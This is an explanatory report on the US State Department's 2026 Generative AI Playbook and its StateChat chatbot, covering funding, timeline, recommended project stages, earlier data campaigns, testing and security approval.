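# The US State Department's generative AI playbook and the StateChat rollout

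## What are StateChat and the playbook?

In July 2026, the US State Department published its Generative AI Playbook, a guide for other federal agencies that want to build AI tools and get their staff to use them. Its worked example is StateChat, a chatbot the department built for its own employees. The trade outlet Nextgov/FCW reported in *State department releases playbook for generative AI* that the department released the guide "quietly". Smith (2026) wrote on 27 July, in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, that the guide had been published the week before.

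Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, and Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, introduced the playbook in a joint letter. They wrote for colleagues elsewhere in government, whether they were still "exploring AI's potential" or already "scaling existing initiatives", and hoped the playbook would be "a companion to you in your AI journey", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

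The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) offers advice that no agency has to follow, and the State Department does not regulate how other agencies buy or run software. StratML, a project that republishes government plans in a machine-readable format, hosts a version of the playbook compiled by ChatGPT. In that version, the department expects each agency to first consult its own lawyers and its security, privacy, records and purchasing offices, and to adapt the advice to its own mission, legal powers and risks. StateChat appears there as a case study, and an agency could follow the advice while choosing another technical design or supplier. The department adds that naming a company's product is not an endorsement.

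The playbook follows a project through seven stages, from early strategy to an assessment of impact. Smith reports that each chapter describes the department's own experience and includes a checklist and a set of lessons, and that an appendix lists the other AI tools State has built. The Department of Homeland Security published an earlier generative AI playbook for the public sector in 2025.

### Who built StateChat and who paid for it

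The Center for Analytics, the department's data and AI office, led the design and deployment of StateChat from within the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology. The work received $18.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects and is run from the General Services Administration.

The fund's money also helps to explain why the State Department wrote a playbook for the rest of the government. *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, the Technology Modernization Fund's project page, lists an interagency playbook as one of four things the department undertook to produce, along with staff guidance and training, a communications effort and changes to existing ways of working. In the playbook, the department describes a product it built itself, and the fund that paid for the product publishes a success story about it. Most of the public figures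 on StateChat come from these two sources.

### A department that runs on written reports

The State Department has a workforce of about 80,000 people and some 270 posts, meaning embassies, consulates and other missions abroad. The department and its posts communicate through formal written messages called cables. In 2023 staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, on top of media summaries, trade analyses and structured reports. Reading one day's cables at a minute each would take 105 hours.

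No one reads every cable, but a particular job may require thirty or forty of them. At a public event in June 2024, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, gave the example of a diplomat who handles energy policy at an embassy for three years, then moves on and leaves behind a pile of cables. The successor has to work out from them what the host government wants, which officials matter and whom the embassy already knows. In *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*, Blinken (2024) said that reading the cables and taking notes would take days, perhaps weeks. The day before the event, he had watched the chatbot pull about 30 cables together in roughly five seconds, after one or two typed requests.

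That was a demonstration in the secretary's office. Blinken praised the result as coherent, which doesn't show that the summary matched the cables, and he did not say that anyone had checked. But the example shows what the department hoped to gain. Blinken wanted diplomats to spend "less time face-to-screen, and more time face-to-face", with software taking over the routine reading and drafting.

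### What a language model does, and what a chatbot adds

Generative AI is AI that creates new content such as text, images, audio or code, according to *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, the CDC's guide for local health departments. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a more technical definition, which says that these models "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data". Users need to know this because it means the models produce material that resembles what they learned from.

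A language model is an AI model that works with text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, repeatedly adjusting it until it can predict well which words come next, then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When someone asks it something, it builds the reply one piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. The reply is often right, but it can also be fluent and wrong because likely wording isn't always true.

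On its own, a model can draw only on the material its developer trained it on. That material ends at a date called the training cutoff. For a commercial model, it also excludes the department's internal cables, which were never on the open internet for a company to collect.

The chatbot is the application around the model. An employee types a request, called a prompt, and may attach a document. The application passes these to the model, along with standing instructions from the people who run the service, and displays the reply. Because the model works from the attached text as well as its training, it can summarise a cable written this morning. According to FedScoop, a department official on a panel in spring 2025 stressed the importance of supplying the model with context in this way.

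So when the department says it built StateChat, it means the application and the secure environment around it, not the model. FedScoop described the chatbot in 2025 as drawing on Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models. The department can change the model, and in 2026 it replaced Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

StateChat runs on what the department calls its enterprise platform, a shared and secured computing service that serves the whole organisation and also hosts other AI tools. Press accounts sometimes use "platform" for StateChat itself. The distinction matters because the department advises other agencies to build a platform that can hold many products, with a chatbot as one of them.

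### Sensitive but unclassified information

*US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the playbook's account begins with staff trying out public chatbots in 2022. Text typed into a public service leaves the government's systems for a company's computers, which gave the department a reason to build its own chatbot. The Technology Modernization Fund says that diplomatic communications need controls that public AI tools lack.

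Other departments set much the same limit. In its generative AI policy of February 2026, the Department of the Interior (2026) lets staff use AI tools over public networks only if they keep sensitive data out of them. Its examples of such data are details that identify someone, material from before a decision, purchasing documents and "controlled unclassified information", a government-wide label for protected material that is not classified.

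The State Department's own label is "sensitive but unclassified", or SBU. The 2002 text of the department's *Foreign Affairs Handbook Volume 5 Handbook 1* defines SBU documents as those that contain no national security information but that the department must still protect from disclosure. It also requires the letters SBU at the top and bottom of the cover, the title page, and the first and last pages. The category remains in use, with its own chapter in the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, separate from the one on storing classified material.

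In 2009, Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, gave a speech in the House of Representatives about the Council on American-Islamic Relations, an advocacy organisation, and placed two State Department cables marked "sensitive" and "SBU" in the Congressional Record, where anyone could read them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009) observed that he might have annoyed the department but had broken no law. It took the episode as proof that the marking was informal and did not bind people outside the department. Unauthorised disclosure of classified documents, by contrast, can be a crime.

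The department has approved StateChat for sensitive but unclassified (SBU) material, but not for anything classified. Employees may therefore enter cables like the two that Wolf published. This approval is the main practical difference between StateChat and the public chatbots that staff had tried before.

### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- May 2024: the Technology Modernization Fund's investment begins, and StateChat enters its first small test.
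- 28 June 2024: Blinken talks publicly about the chatbot, by then in wider testing, and Matthew Graviss, the chief data and AI officer at the time, gives its name. The department also opens AI.State, an internal site with training videos, AI tools and a library of prompts.
- Late 2024: the department launches StateChat for its staff, by the dating in FedScoop's *StateChat*, an award notice.
- 9 June 2025: a cable announces that StateChat will help choose the members of the panels that decide on Foreign Service promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025).
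- 26 August to 26 September 2025: the department surveys StateChat's users about the time it saves them.
- 30 September 2025: the department releases a strategy that joins its plans for data and for AI, which MeriTalk reported as its AI plan for 2026.
- Early 2026: the department takes Anthropic's models off its platform, citing a presidential direction to cancel the company's contracts, in a statement reproduced in Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*.
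- June 2026: the department counts more than 62,000 users.
- July 2026: the playbook appears.
- 22 September 2026: President Trump tells the United Nations General Assembly that the government will rename AI "super intelligence". An official orders the change the same day in the bureau that deals with the UN and other international bodies, reports Lee (2026), in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*.
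- October 2026: the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. This appears to be the latest public description of the StateChat programme as of December 2026.

The launch date is less certain than the others. Smith writes that the survey of August and September 2025 came after one year of use across the department, which suggests a launch around the end of summer 2024. FedScoop's "late 2024" fits the other events better, since the funding arrived in May and two tests, the first lasting several weeks and the second five months, had to come before the launch. The two dates are only a few months apart, but the difference affects any claim about how fast StateChat spread in its first year.

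In October 2026 a department cable told staff to write "super intelligence" for AI in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The playbook came out three months earlier under the older name, so readers will meet both terms. The new term can cause confusion because researchers already used it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human being, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. Nobody at the department has described StateChat as such a system.

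## What steps does the playbook set out, and how long do they take?

Smith lists the rough duration that the State Department gives each of the playbook's seven stages. Two of the stages, alpha and beta, have names common in software development. Alpha is the first small test of an unfinished product, and beta is the wider test that follows.

| Stage | Advised duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | 2 to 3 years | Write strategies for data and AI, and secure the people, money and computing platform |
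| Alpha | 4 to 6 months | Find out with a few testers whether a secure, working tool is possible |
| Beta | 4 to 6 months | Find out with many more users whether the tool is useful |
| Launch | 4 to 6 weeks | Open the tool to the whole workforce |
| Adoption | 6 to 8 months | Get staff to use it, through training and support |
| Deeper functions | 4 to 6 months | Fit the tool into complex work processes and add agents, AI systems that carry out steps in other software |
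| Impact assessment | 6 to 8 weeks | Measure what the tool has changed, through surveys and focus groups |

In the alpha chapter of the StratML version, the State Department describes an early StateChat that allowed each user one conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and took hours to process a document. The first testers still quickly showed the team how much people needed document uploads and links to the department's own data. The department's lesson for other agencies is to start before the team feels ready.

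### The execution checklist

Besides the checklist in each chapter, the playbook has a shorter one for the project as a whole. Its main items, in the order in which Nextgov/FCW reported them, are:

1. Write a strategy for governing data and AI, then run small pilots and expand those that show value.
2. Set up a dedicated innovation team, with a way of working that lets officials develop the technology and the rules for it as they learn.
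3. Build a shared platform that can hold several products.
4. Find partners inside and outside the agency, work with the cybersecurity staff, and release a minimum viable product, meaning the simplest version that people can use.
5. Widen access gradually, open channels for feedback such as office hours, and define when beta testing ends.
6. Plan a launch in several phases and win the support of the agency's leaders.
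7. After the launch, let users create AI tools of their own, bring several functions into one interface, and measure the results.

Much of this is organisational work, and an agency could do a good deal of it before choosing a language model.

### How long the whole plan takes

The seven stages take about 44 to 65 months if an agency completes them one after another. Groundwork makes up more than half of that time. An agency that has already finished its groundwork needs another 20 to 29 months, and would be ready to open the tool to all its staff after the first 8 to 12 months.

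These totals assume that the stages don't overlap and that nothing else delays the work. Security approval could easily delay it. According to Smith, StateChat took a year to get its authority to operate, the formal clearance that a federal computer system needs before use. That is as long as the slowest alpha and beta combined. In the StratML version, the State Department explains that a conditional approval let the team move on to beta in the meantime. An agency that can't get conditional approval should probably add several months to its plan.

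### How StateChat's own schedule compares

The department's own groundwork took about three years, roughly matching the playbook's advice, if counted from its 2021 data strategy to the arrival of Technology Modernization Fund money in May 2024. But its Center for Analytics dates from 2019, so an agency without its own data and AI office may need longer than the playbook suggests.

StateChat's alpha phase, in which about 150 people tested the tool over several weeks, was much shorter than the four to six months that the department now advises. But the team had a long head start. Nextgov/FCW's *State’s AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024) reports that by that September the department had been working on AI tools for its staff for roughly a year and a half, and that the team had tried several models before settling on OpenAI's. The several weeks also cover only testing, while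 an agency that follows the playbook must assemble a team and build a prototype during alpha too, so the longer estimate is safer to plan around. Beta lasted five months, in the middle of the advised range.

Adoption took longer than the playbook's six to eight months. By September 2025, at least nine months after the launch, 45,000 to 50,000 of the department's 80,000 workers were using the chatbot, according to Defense One (2025). Fletcher said reaching them had taken "a huge amount of education and training". A month earlier, she had answered a question about whether staff were allowed to use it. At least 12,000 more people had started using it by June 2026. An agency that had budgeted for eight months of training would have run out of money while many of its staff had yet to try the tool.

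The department went from funding to the end of its impact survey in under 17 months, compared with the 20 to 29 months it advises. It was faster partly because its alpha was short and it surveyed users before it had finished adding deeper functions. In July 2026, ten months after the survey closed, it still described systems of coordinated agents as its next direction. So the department did not follow the last two stages strictly in order, and other agencies have little reason to. An agency that waited until the last functions were added could go up to two and a half years after groundwork without a full assessment of whether the tool helps.

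### When did StateChat launch?

Sources disagree on whether StateChat launched in late summer or late 2024. Blinken mentioned "beta testing of our chatbot" on 28 June, so the five-month beta had begun by then and should have ended by late November. This gives some support to the later date.

The earlier date fits the user numbers better. Smith reports that beta ended with 8,000 users and that the total rose from 12,000 to 23,000 in the first quarter of live operation. Nextgov/FCW reported 10,000 users in September 2024, so beta would have ended by then. But a five-month beta that ended by September must have started by April, before the money for alpha arrived.

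The conflict has two possible explanations. The team may have begun testing before the funding, since it had been working on AI tools for more than a year. Or the department may have rounded nine or ten months of use up to a year when it described its survey, and counted its users differently on different occasions. The stage names don't show which explanation is right, because the September article describes several teams as "now overseeing alpha testing" when thousands of people were already using the chatbot. The evidence therefore only places StateChat's launch between late August and early December 2024.

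### Why the steps come in this order

The department puts strategy first because it believes an AI project can fail before anyone writes any software. The StratML version lists the usual causes as conflicting goals, sceptical colleagues, and a shortage of expertise, support or money. Graviss gave a more practical reason in an interview with Nextgov/FCW (2024). When other parts of the department asked his office for an AI model, his staff would reply, "Sure, send us the data," but the data wouldn't be ready. A strategy that begins with data deals with this problem before a project depends on it.

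However, the department did not strictly follow the order it recommends. It began work on AI tools for staff some months before it signed its AI strategy in October 2023. Graviss said that he and Fletcher started with public tools and public data, for jobs such as summarising the news, while others prepared the infrastructure and the department's own data. These early projects carried little risk and got staff used to the technology. The StratML version also includes small pilots in the groundwork stage. An agency can reasonably read "strategy before pilots" as a rule about sensitive data and large spending, and let its staff experiment with harmless material from the start.

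The department also advises agencies to develop policy and technology at the same time. Its project teams included users, developers and the officials who write the rules, so that they could find gaps in the rules by experimenting. Officials who write every rule first have to guess how people will use the tool, while a team that builds first may end up with a product that can't pass a security review.

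Gharun Lacy, who led cybersecurity at the department's Diplomatic Security Service, told Nextgov/FCW that involving security staff early had sped the project up. His directorate was among the main early users, so his staff could see problems for themselves without surveying anyone. Lacy had no similar project to compare StateChat with, but his claim is plausible because approval took a year. If the team had finished the chatbot before applying, staff might have waited up to a year longer for it.

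Finally, the department wants agencies to decide in advance what will end beta. In the StratML version, its own conditions were that the main functions worked reliably under heavy use, the team had fixed the critical defects, users liked the tool and kept coming back, and the support staff and the department's leaders were ready for a larger audience. The department held a few essential functions to a near-perfect standard and accepted some flaws in less risky ones. Setting conditions in advance protects a project from launching just because a date has arrived, or testing forever because the product is never perfect. But that version gives no numbers for the conditions, so an agency would have to decide for itself how many users must return or how many failures are too many, and a team eager to launch could set lenient limits.

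### Can a plan this long keep up with the technology?

The playbook's schedule is much slower than the pace of change in language models. An agency that began its groundwork when the playbook came out in July 2026 would start its launch between March 2029 and July 2030. Completing all seven stages takes at least 44 months, as long as the time between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the playbook's publication.

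Long plans have already gone out of date in this way. Kris Saling, one of the US Army's chief technology officers, acknowledged in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* that the Army wrote most of its AI strategy in 2018, before generative AI tools were widely available. The State Department's own AI strategy lasted two years before a combined data and AI strategy replaced it in 2025.

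Part of the department's approach is to start small and keep changing the product. Fletcher told PYMNTS that the department used to test new technology carefully and then treat it as "etched in stone". With StateChat, it gave an unfinished version to 300 people and then to about 3,000, and their comments shaped what the team built next. These figures differ from the playbook's 150 and 8,000, perhaps because she was describing points in between. Users often noticed the effects of a change before the team could see them in its usage data. Two years on, the approach is much the same. Nextgov/FCW's summary of a sponsored October 2026 webcast with Erik Peterson, StateChat's product owner, described the target as "always moving".

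The playbook also recommends building a platform that will outlast any one model. The State Department wrote its contracts and security controls broadly enough to cover new applications, and staff have since used the platform for more than 120 projects of their own. The Energy Department has taken a similar approach, with a chatbot inside a wider platform called Joulix.

The first product can appear before the platform is complete. According to the playbook, as quoted in MeriTalk's *state dept releases genai playbook*, important parts of the platform "came next", after StateChat. They included secure connections that let other software use the models, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for trying out new ideas.

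StateChat stayed in service in early 2026 when its model changed from Claude to GPT-4.1. The drawback was older training data, which ended in May 2024 for the new model and June 2025 for the old one, according to Briefly. A good platform lets an agency change models without starting again, but the replacement may not be better.

The groundwork is the longest stage, and a good argument for spending that time is that organised data, trained staff, broad contracts and a working relationship with the security office all remain useful when the model changes. Test results and user surveys are less durable because they describe the tool with a particular model. The department changed StateChat's model only months after its impact survey closed, and published the survey's results in the playbook after the change. An agency that wants current evidence will have to repeat at least some of its testing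 and impact assessment each time it switches models. The playbook's durations do not appear to include this repeated work.

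## What did the department have in place before StateChat?

StateChat received its first funding in May 2024 and was in its second, wider round of testing by the end of June. The State Department could move that fast because it didn't have to hire a team or write rules first. It already had an office that built data tools and had run a series of short projects with users and policy staff.

StateChat needed the people and the rules from the first day. The State Department says in the StratML version of its playbook that the earliest StateChat had no connection to the department's internal systems, so the years spent organising its data probably did little for that version. That work became important once users asked for links to the data.

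### The Center for Analytics

The department dates its Center for Analytics to 2019, though Federal News Network's *State Department establishes enterprise-level data, analytics hub* places the public launch in January, apparently of 2020. The Center was to give data tools and training to everyone from diplomats to the secretary of state, according to FedScoop's *State Department calls new Center for Analytics a 'strategic milestone'*. Its early work included forecasting security trends in 5G wireless networks and tracking foreign adversaries' activities.

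The *Enterprise Analytics Report* explains that chief data officers across the government have been writing data strategies since 2020 to comply with the Evidence Act, a law on the use of data in policymaking. The State Department gave itself until September 2021 to build a data workforce, a data catalogue and its first data strategy, according to its *Data Informed Diplomacy* (2021).

The Center began in a management office, outside the technology bureau, so it needed allies. Secretary of State Blinken's support and cooperation with the chief information officer were both critical to its work, according to Government Executive (2023).

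### The strategies of 2021, 2023 and 2025

The data strategy came out on time in September 2021. Spokojny (2021), in *State's New Data Strategy*, thought it could lead to the most consequential upgrade of American diplomacy in a generation. The strategy was deliberately general because Graviss and his deputy, Garrett Berntsen, expected priorities to change too quickly for a detailed plan. In *How do you make the State Department data-driven?*, they described a loose outline for three to five years, which the department would carry out through short projects.

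By their account, the strategy also helped with recruitment. Dozens of data scientists joined in its first year, and an effort to hire at least 50 more drew over 400 applications within days. So the department already had some of the people it would need for AI before ChatGPT existed.

The AI strategy followed in October 2023, seven months before StateChat received funding. *Department of State Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024) lists the strategy's four goals as secure infrastructure, a workforce comfortable with AI, responsible use and experimentation. These goals are broad, and the rules the department wrote around the same time were probably more useful to the StateChat team. The department added a chapter on AI to its Foreign Affairs Manual in 2023 and issued guidance on public generative AI tools in January 2024, covering permitted uses, information security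 and record-keeping. Department policy also requires a person to check everything generative AI produces, regardless of who will read it.

The combined data and AI strategy of September 2025 came too late to help launch StateChat. According to MeriTalk, it created a group to coordinate AI spending, a register of AI risks and a dashboard to track progress. The department also promised wider use of Data.State, an internal catalogue that already held more than 1,400 data assets. The playbook presents all three strategies as groundwork, but the first two are a better guide to what an agency needs before building a chatbot.

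### How a campaign worked

Graviss and Berntsen credited much of the department's progress to what they called campaigns. In each one, a mixed team worked on a single subject for six months. Their account and the StratML version describe roughly these steps:

1. **Choose a subject that leaders and staff already care about.** The first two campaigns, which began in October 2021, dealt with competition with China and with diversity in the department's workforce. Graviss and Berntsen doubted that anyone would get excited about a "data quality working group".
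2. **Assemble a mixed team.** It included analysts, engineers, communications staff and specialists in data policy and data-sharing agreements, and it worked directly with users.
3. **Study the existing work and set ambitious goals.** The team asked both leaders and working staff what they needed. Graviss and Berntsen summed up their approach to goals as "12-8-4": plan twelve things and finish eight, which is still four more than anyone thought possible.
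4. **Build something early and test it on a small group.** Engineers changed the product as comments came in, while policy specialists dealt with gaps in the rules.
5. **Write down what worked and what failed.** The team shared these lessons so that later projects could reuse them.

The diversity campaign shows why policy staff belonged on the team. One of its main products was a new data policy, which made personnel information easier to use while protecting individual privacy. The team also published a demographic report and dashboard, according to *Key Mile Marker Reached on Road to State Department's Data Maturity* (Graviss, 2022). A team of only engineers might have built the dashboard and then found that it didn't have permission to use the data.

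The work on China was closer to what StateChat would later do. It led to tools for tracking Chinese activity around the world and a prototype that used machine learning to find patterns in millions of diplomatic cables. The department had this prototype by about September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so it had already tried to solve the problem of too many cables with an older kind of AI.

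The next two campaigns dealt with cybersecurity and multilateral diplomacy. The Center ran twelve in all during the roughly three years between the first campaigns and StateChat's launch. A campaign chosen because the secretary cares about its subject may lose support when the secretary leaves. Most of the evidence that campaigns work comes from the people who ran them.

### An example: AI for Reports Modernization

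The StratML version gives detailed figures for one campaign, AI for Reports Modernization, which it describes as an early generative AI pilot. The campaign helped the department meet a new accounting standard that required federal agencies, from fiscal 2024, to record most leases as both an asset and a liability.

The State Department had more than 16,000 property leases around the world. Staff at over 200 overseas locations entered the lease details, and the department used AI to digitise documents, translate them and extract the key data.

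All the figures for its results come from the department, and the StratML version does not explain how they were calculated. Simple arithmetic and the department's audited accounts allow a partial check. The State Department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) gives a total lease liability of $2,878 million in September 2025.

| The department's figure | How far it can be checked |
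|---|---|
| More than 115,000 documents processed | About seven documents per lease, which is plausible if most of them concerned leases |
| 76,500 hours saved | About 40 minutes per document, but there is no published measurement of how long the work took by hand |
| $6 million in costs avoided | About $78 for each hour saved, so this is probably the same saving expressed in money |
| Financial data 28% more accurate | Impossible to check without the starting level and the definition of accuracy |
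| More than $800 million in lease liability tracked | A little over a quarter of the total in the 2025 accounts |

The StratML version adds that the project later won a "Best-in-Class" award. This appears to be the award that AGA, an association for government finance staff, gave the department in May 2025. AI may have helped the department earn it, but AGA was recognising the lease disclosures in the department's 2024 financial report and its use of the new standard.

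The department's outside auditor, Kearney & Company, found problems in the underlying data. Its *Independent Auditor's Report* for fiscal 2024 describes a "significant number of exceptions" in the leases the firm tested. In some cases, the lease agreements did not support the data behind the department's calculations. The auditor classed this as a significant deficiency, a weakness serious enough to report to those in charge, and the department corrected its accounts.

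A year later, Kearney & Company's *Independent Auditor's Report* for fiscal 2025 again lists unsupported and missing lease data. It also says the department's lease reporting tool could not calculate the required accounting entries automatically. The auditor pointed to staff's uneven understanding of how and when to record a lease. It tested leases in general, so its findings don't show whether the AI made mistakes. The campaign may well have saved a lot of manual work, but the department still did not have reliable lease records.

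There is better evidence from another early project, in which the department trained a machine-learning model to help decide which old cables it could declassify and tried it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. Eric Stein, a department official, said in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* that the model matched human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time and cut staff hours by at least 60%. Stein worked with the Center for Analytics on this and two other pilots, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*. These are also the department's own figures, but they compare the model with people doing the same job, so another agency could repeat the test.

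### What the $18.2 million bought

By May 2024 the department had a team, some experience and a first set of rules. The Technology Modernization Fund's $18.2 million helped it turn an existing effort into a service for the whole workforce. The fund says the money paid for infrastructure, governance and training. The StratML version also lists specialist hiring, secure connections to the models and closed environments for experiments. Neither account includes a breakdown of the spending.

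The $18.2 million works out at about $230 for each of the department's 80,000 workers, but StateChat cost more than that. Smith reports that the Technology Modernization Fund paid for only part of it, and the sum excludes the years of work before May 2024. The department has committed the full amount. The fund lists the repayment status as 40%, which suggests that at least part of the money is a loan.

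The fund argues that ordinary agency budgets could not have paid for the project quickly enough. The argument is reasonable, though the fund has an interest in making it. An agency can often run a small pilot with existing staff, but a secure service for tens of thousands of people needs a large sum at once. The playbook also recommends outside funding to move from a promising pilot to regular use.

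### The team and its partners

The StateChat team started out small and informal. As the number of users grew, it came to cover six functions, which the StratML version recommends for a mature team:

- **Product owner:** a business leader who decides what to build first and wins support from senior officials.
- **Application development:** engineers and data scientists who build the chatbot.
- **Platform and governance:** technologists and security analysts who get the underlying system approved and run it safely.
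- **Testing:** specialists who check new functions against the product owner's requirements.
- **Customer success:** communications and training staff who help people use the tool.
- **Innovation and research:** specialists who try out new technology and build prototypes.

Much of this work is not programming. The mix resembles a campaign team's, but StateChat's team did not disband after six months.

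The department also had outside partners, including three federal fellowship programmes, two universities, four major AI laboratories, and various consultancies and vendors. The fellowships supplied specialists, and private companies supplied products, technical help and pre-trained models. The StratML version doesn't name any of these partners, but the laboratories presumably included OpenAI and Anthropic, and the vendors presumably included Palantir and Microsoft.

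Outside experts could not replace people who knew the department, and the playbook advises agencies to train their existing staff as well. By September 2024 the department had also placed 15 chief data officers in individual bureaus, where they coordinated AI work and served as the Center's contacts.

### The 2025 reorganisation

In 2025 the department went through what it calls its most significant reorganisation since the Cold War. It laid off staff, closed offices that it considered redundant or outside its core work, and merged administrative functions. The department describes these changes only in general terms in its financial report, and it is unclear whether the Center for Analytics lost any staff.

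The Center survived, but its place in the department and its leadership changed. In September 2024 it was still in the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions, with Graviss in charge. By July 2026 it had moved to the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, and Amy Ritualo was acting chief data and AI officer, MeriTalk reported. The timing suggests the move was part of the reorganisation.

The playbook describes the Center as part of the technology bureau, but for at least most of StateChat's development it was a separate office that had to work closely with that bureau. An agency that wants to copy the department's structure, but whose data office is outside its IT department, therefore doesn't need to merge the two first.

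## How was StateChat tested and cleared for sensitive information?

Once it had a team and funding, the State Department started with a very limited version of StateChat. Each user had a single conversation, which StateChat deleted after 24 hours, so someone who began a report on Monday had to explain it again on Wednesday. The chatbot wasn't connected to the department's internal systems, so users had to find a cable themselves and then wait hours for the chatbot to process it.

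The team deliberately kept the alpha prototype sparse, with one short-lived conversation per person. According to the StratML version of the State Department's playbook, alpha was meant to expose basic failures quickly. This simple version was enough to test whether the team could offer a secure chatbot that worked from Washington and from embassies around the world and avoided unacceptable output, such as toxic language.

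### What the 150 testers checked

The department chose its roughly 150 alpha testers mainly for their knowledge. They included AI experts, cybersecurity staff, people from the offices that write the rules on security and responsible AI, and known heavy users of generative AI. They checked whether the login controls and main functions worked and how well the system resisted attack. Several cybersecurity teams also examined whether StateChat could safely handle sensitive information in realistic work.

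Within weeks the team had set up an office hour for questions, a feedback button inside the chatbot, a weekly newsletter and a discussion group on Microsoft Teams. Testers asked for document uploads and links to internal data, which the team could probably have predicted because the department relies heavily on cables. The requests still helped the developers decide which improvements to make first.

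A group like this is good at finding security holes, but it is a poor guide to how an ordinary consular officer would react to the tool, because specialists and enthusiasts forgive faults that would put other people off. The department relied on the much larger beta test to find out how ordinary staff would react.

### Three layers of testing

The department tested each major release of the prototype in three ways. The last column of this table gives invented examples of faults to show why one kind of test could not replace another.

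| Layer | What the department checked | A fault it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Performance under heavy load, security controls, access for people with disabilities, and whether an update had broken older functions | The chatbot stops responding when thousands of people log in |
| AI performance testing | Accuracy in context, misinformation, cybersecurity, ease of use and reliability | A fluent summary gets a foreign minister's position wrong |
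| User acceptance testing | Whether groups of prospective users could do real work with it | The answers are accurate but too long to be useful |

Functional testing is routine for any government software. The accessibility check, for instance, comes from Section 508, which legally requires federal technology to be usable by people with disabilities.

AI performance is harder to test because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A team usually writes test questions, decides what a good answer must contain, scores the model's replies, and repeats the test after every change. The Palantir system that StateChat runs on came with software for this. The State Department's *Brand Name Justification* (2025), which explains why the department wanted to buy only from Palantir, calls the company's evaluation tools critical for "high-fidelity, bias-free responses" from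 StateChat.

That wording deserves some caution, because no test can show that a chatbot is free of bias, only that it did well on the questions in the test. The document was also written to defend a purchase, and its arithmetic is careless. It reports 42 industry responses, gives reasons for rejecting all 42, and then describes a review of "the remaining three". The document is good evidence that the department had tools for testing StateChat's answers, but not that the answers were good.

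### The independent evaluation

The department relied heavily on a separate testing team before the launch. Graviss reported to the White House budget office that, by September 2024, the department had set up an independent group to measure AI systems' initial performance and keep monitoring them. The group seems to have been independent of the developers. The StratML version lists it among the department's internal partners, so this was not an outside audit.

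The evaluators drew on a 2020 executive order about trustworthy AI in government and on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST's framework describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- Valid and reliable: it does its job accurately and keeps doing so.
- Safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment.
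- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures.
- Accountable and transparent: people can find out how it works and who answers for it.
- Explainable and interpretable: users can understand how it reached a result and what the result means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not treat groups of people unjustly.

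NIST treats the first characteristic as the foundation for the others, since an inaccurate system is hard to trust however secure it is. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, a full log of every StateChat conversation would make it easier to hold someone accountable for a mistake, but would leave the department with more personal information to protect.

Six of the seven names in the StratML version match NIST's. The seventh is "Fair with Contextual Accuracy Maintained", which doesn't mention bias. ChatGPT compiled that version, so the change may not be the department's own and isn't good evidence that the evaluators ignored bias. Graviss named harmful bias in 2024 as a risk the department had to manage, and the Palantir document shows that bias was still a stated concern a year later.

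The evaluation also covered ten categories of risk "tailored to diplomatic AI systems". The StratML version doesn't name them, but Graviss's report suggests what some of them may have been. It takes several risks from the twelve in NIST's separate guide to generative AI, such as data privacy and confabulation, in which a model makes something up and presents it as fact. The report also mentions homogenisation, where many people's work starts to sound alike, and problems in how people and AI work together, such as trusting the machine too much. A cable with an invented quotation from a foreign official could mislead Washington, and a hundred embassies that use one chatbot might begin to send reports with the same slant.

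### Which results are public?

The department does not appear to have published any figures from these tests, such as an error rate for StateChat's summaries, a count of successful attacks, or a comparison between releases. It can publish such figures, since it has reported how often its declassification model agreed with human reviewers.

StateChat moved from alpha to beta and later received security approval, so officials considered the results good enough. Outsiders can't tell how good they were. MeriTalk reports that the department developed "novel testing procedures" alongside the chatbot. Another agency could copy the outline of those procedures, but it would have no StateChat score to compare with its own.

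Without figures on StateChat's accuracy, the department's rule that a person must check everything generative AI produces matters more. A quick check may be enough if StateChat misreports one cable in a thousand, but if it misreports one in twenty, staff need to go back to the original almost every time.

### How a federal system gets security approval

Besides testing StateChat, the department had to approve it under the Federal Information Security Management Act, or FISMA, before staff could regularly use it with sensitive information. Congress passed the law in 2002 and updated it in 2014. It requires agencies to protect their information in proportion to the harm that its loss or misuse would cause. CMS's *System Authorization*, a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, explains that every federal system must meet the law's security requirements before it operates, and that officials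 must renew the approval periodically.

In outline, the process works like this:

1. The agency rates how much harm a failure of the system could cause.
2. It selects the security controls that go with that rating. These are specific safeguards, such as encryption, limits on who can see which data, and logs of what users do.
3. The project team puts the controls in place and documents them.
4. Assessors test the controls and list the remaining weaknesses.
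5. A senior official decides whether the system may operate.
6. The team keeps monitoring the system and fixing problems after approval.

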